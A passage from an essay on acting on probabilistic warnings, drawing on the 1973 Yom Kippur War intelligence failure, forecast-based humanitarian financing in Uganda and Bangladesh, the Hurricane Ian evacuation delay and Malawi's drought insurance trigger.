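If a leader acts on a 10% chance of war, her preparations will usually prove unnecessary, and her opponents will point this out. In the spring of 1973, Israel's army raised its readiness for an attack that Zeira thought unlikely. No attack came, and his reputation grew. If a leader announces the probability beforehand, she can explain that she expects the precaution to be unnecessary nine times in ten. McMahon and colleagues' findings give some reason to think the public would then be more forgiving. But a wrong inflation forecast did their participants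 very little harm, whereas a needless mobilization takes people away from their jobs and families.

Probabilities can also make it less clear who should act. On the night of October 7, 1973, the minister Natan Peled asked his colleagues why the government had called up the reserves so late, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. The Agranat Commission later called for the dismissal of Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* criticizes the commission for bias and for concentrating on Zeira and his head of research.

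The phrase "low probability" made it hard to divide the blame because it combined an estimate of the danger with a hint that nobody needed to act. If Zeira had given a number and the government had set a threshold for calling up the reserves, investigators could have judged his estimate and the government's threshold separately. Someone would still have needed the authority and the duty to order the call-up once the number passed the threshold.

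### Deciding in advance

A warning can include a recommendation as well as probabilities, a combination that worked well in Bolton and Katok's game. The recommendation should state its threshold. The river town's warning could read: "Move people if the chance of wall failure is above 3%. Today it is 5%." A factory behind the same wall could then replace the 3% with its own threshold.

Before a disaster threatens, humanitarian agencies agree on the probability that will trigger action, what they will do and how they will fund it. The Red Cross and Red Crescent call this forecast-based financing. In a pilot project in Uganda, which Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues described in 2016, planners considered how often the Red Cross was willing to take each precaution "in vain". They then chose a flood probability that would keep false alarms within that limit.

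They also considered how long each precaution would remain useful. Suppose an agency hands out water purification tablets that families can use for a month, because a flood is forecast for next week. If the flood comes two weeks late, the tablets still help. An ordinary accuracy record would count a false alarm and a missed event, even though the agency made the right decision.

The United Nations used triggers of this kind in Bangladesh in July 2020. Agencies began preparing when a ten-day forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a flood of a size expected about once every five years. They acted when a five-day forecast showed the river passing a set danger mark. The UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of roughly 23,000 households.

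Ashley Pople and colleagues found that families who had received the money were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood than families who had not, and they were still eating better three months later. The researchers did not assign the cash at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison was also between cash and no cash, so it is weaker evidence of how much families gained from getting the money early.

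If agencies send cash only when the probability of a flood reaches 50%, they will miss many floods that are unlikely but still dangerous. A lower threshold might be worthwhile, because cash is useful to a poor family even if the river stays low. But agencies have to balance that benefit against the needs of the next emergency, since each payment made when no flood follows leaves less money for it.

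Triggers can also fail because officials don't follow them. Before Hurricane Ian, officials in Lee County waited to order evacuations even though the forecast had reportedly reached the threshold in their own plan. The Bangladesh plan left less room for delay, because the agencies had already agreed on what they would do and who would pay.

In other cases, the trigger is wrong. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that uses rainfall data and a computer model to decide when to pay. During the severe drought of 2016, the model at first indicated that no payment was due, although millions of people needed food. The model was set up for a slower-maturing maize than farmers had planted. The agency eventually paid about $8 million, months after the government had declared an emergency. This trigger used past rainfall instead of a forecast, but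 a wrong assumption could also prevent a forecast trigger from releasing money.

A plan could guard against both failures by letting officials act before the trigger is reached and requiring a named official to give written reasons for any delay after it is reached. In Lee County, an official would have had to explain the delay while there was still time to act. In Malawi, aid agencies could have released money based on reports of failing crops, without waiting for the model.
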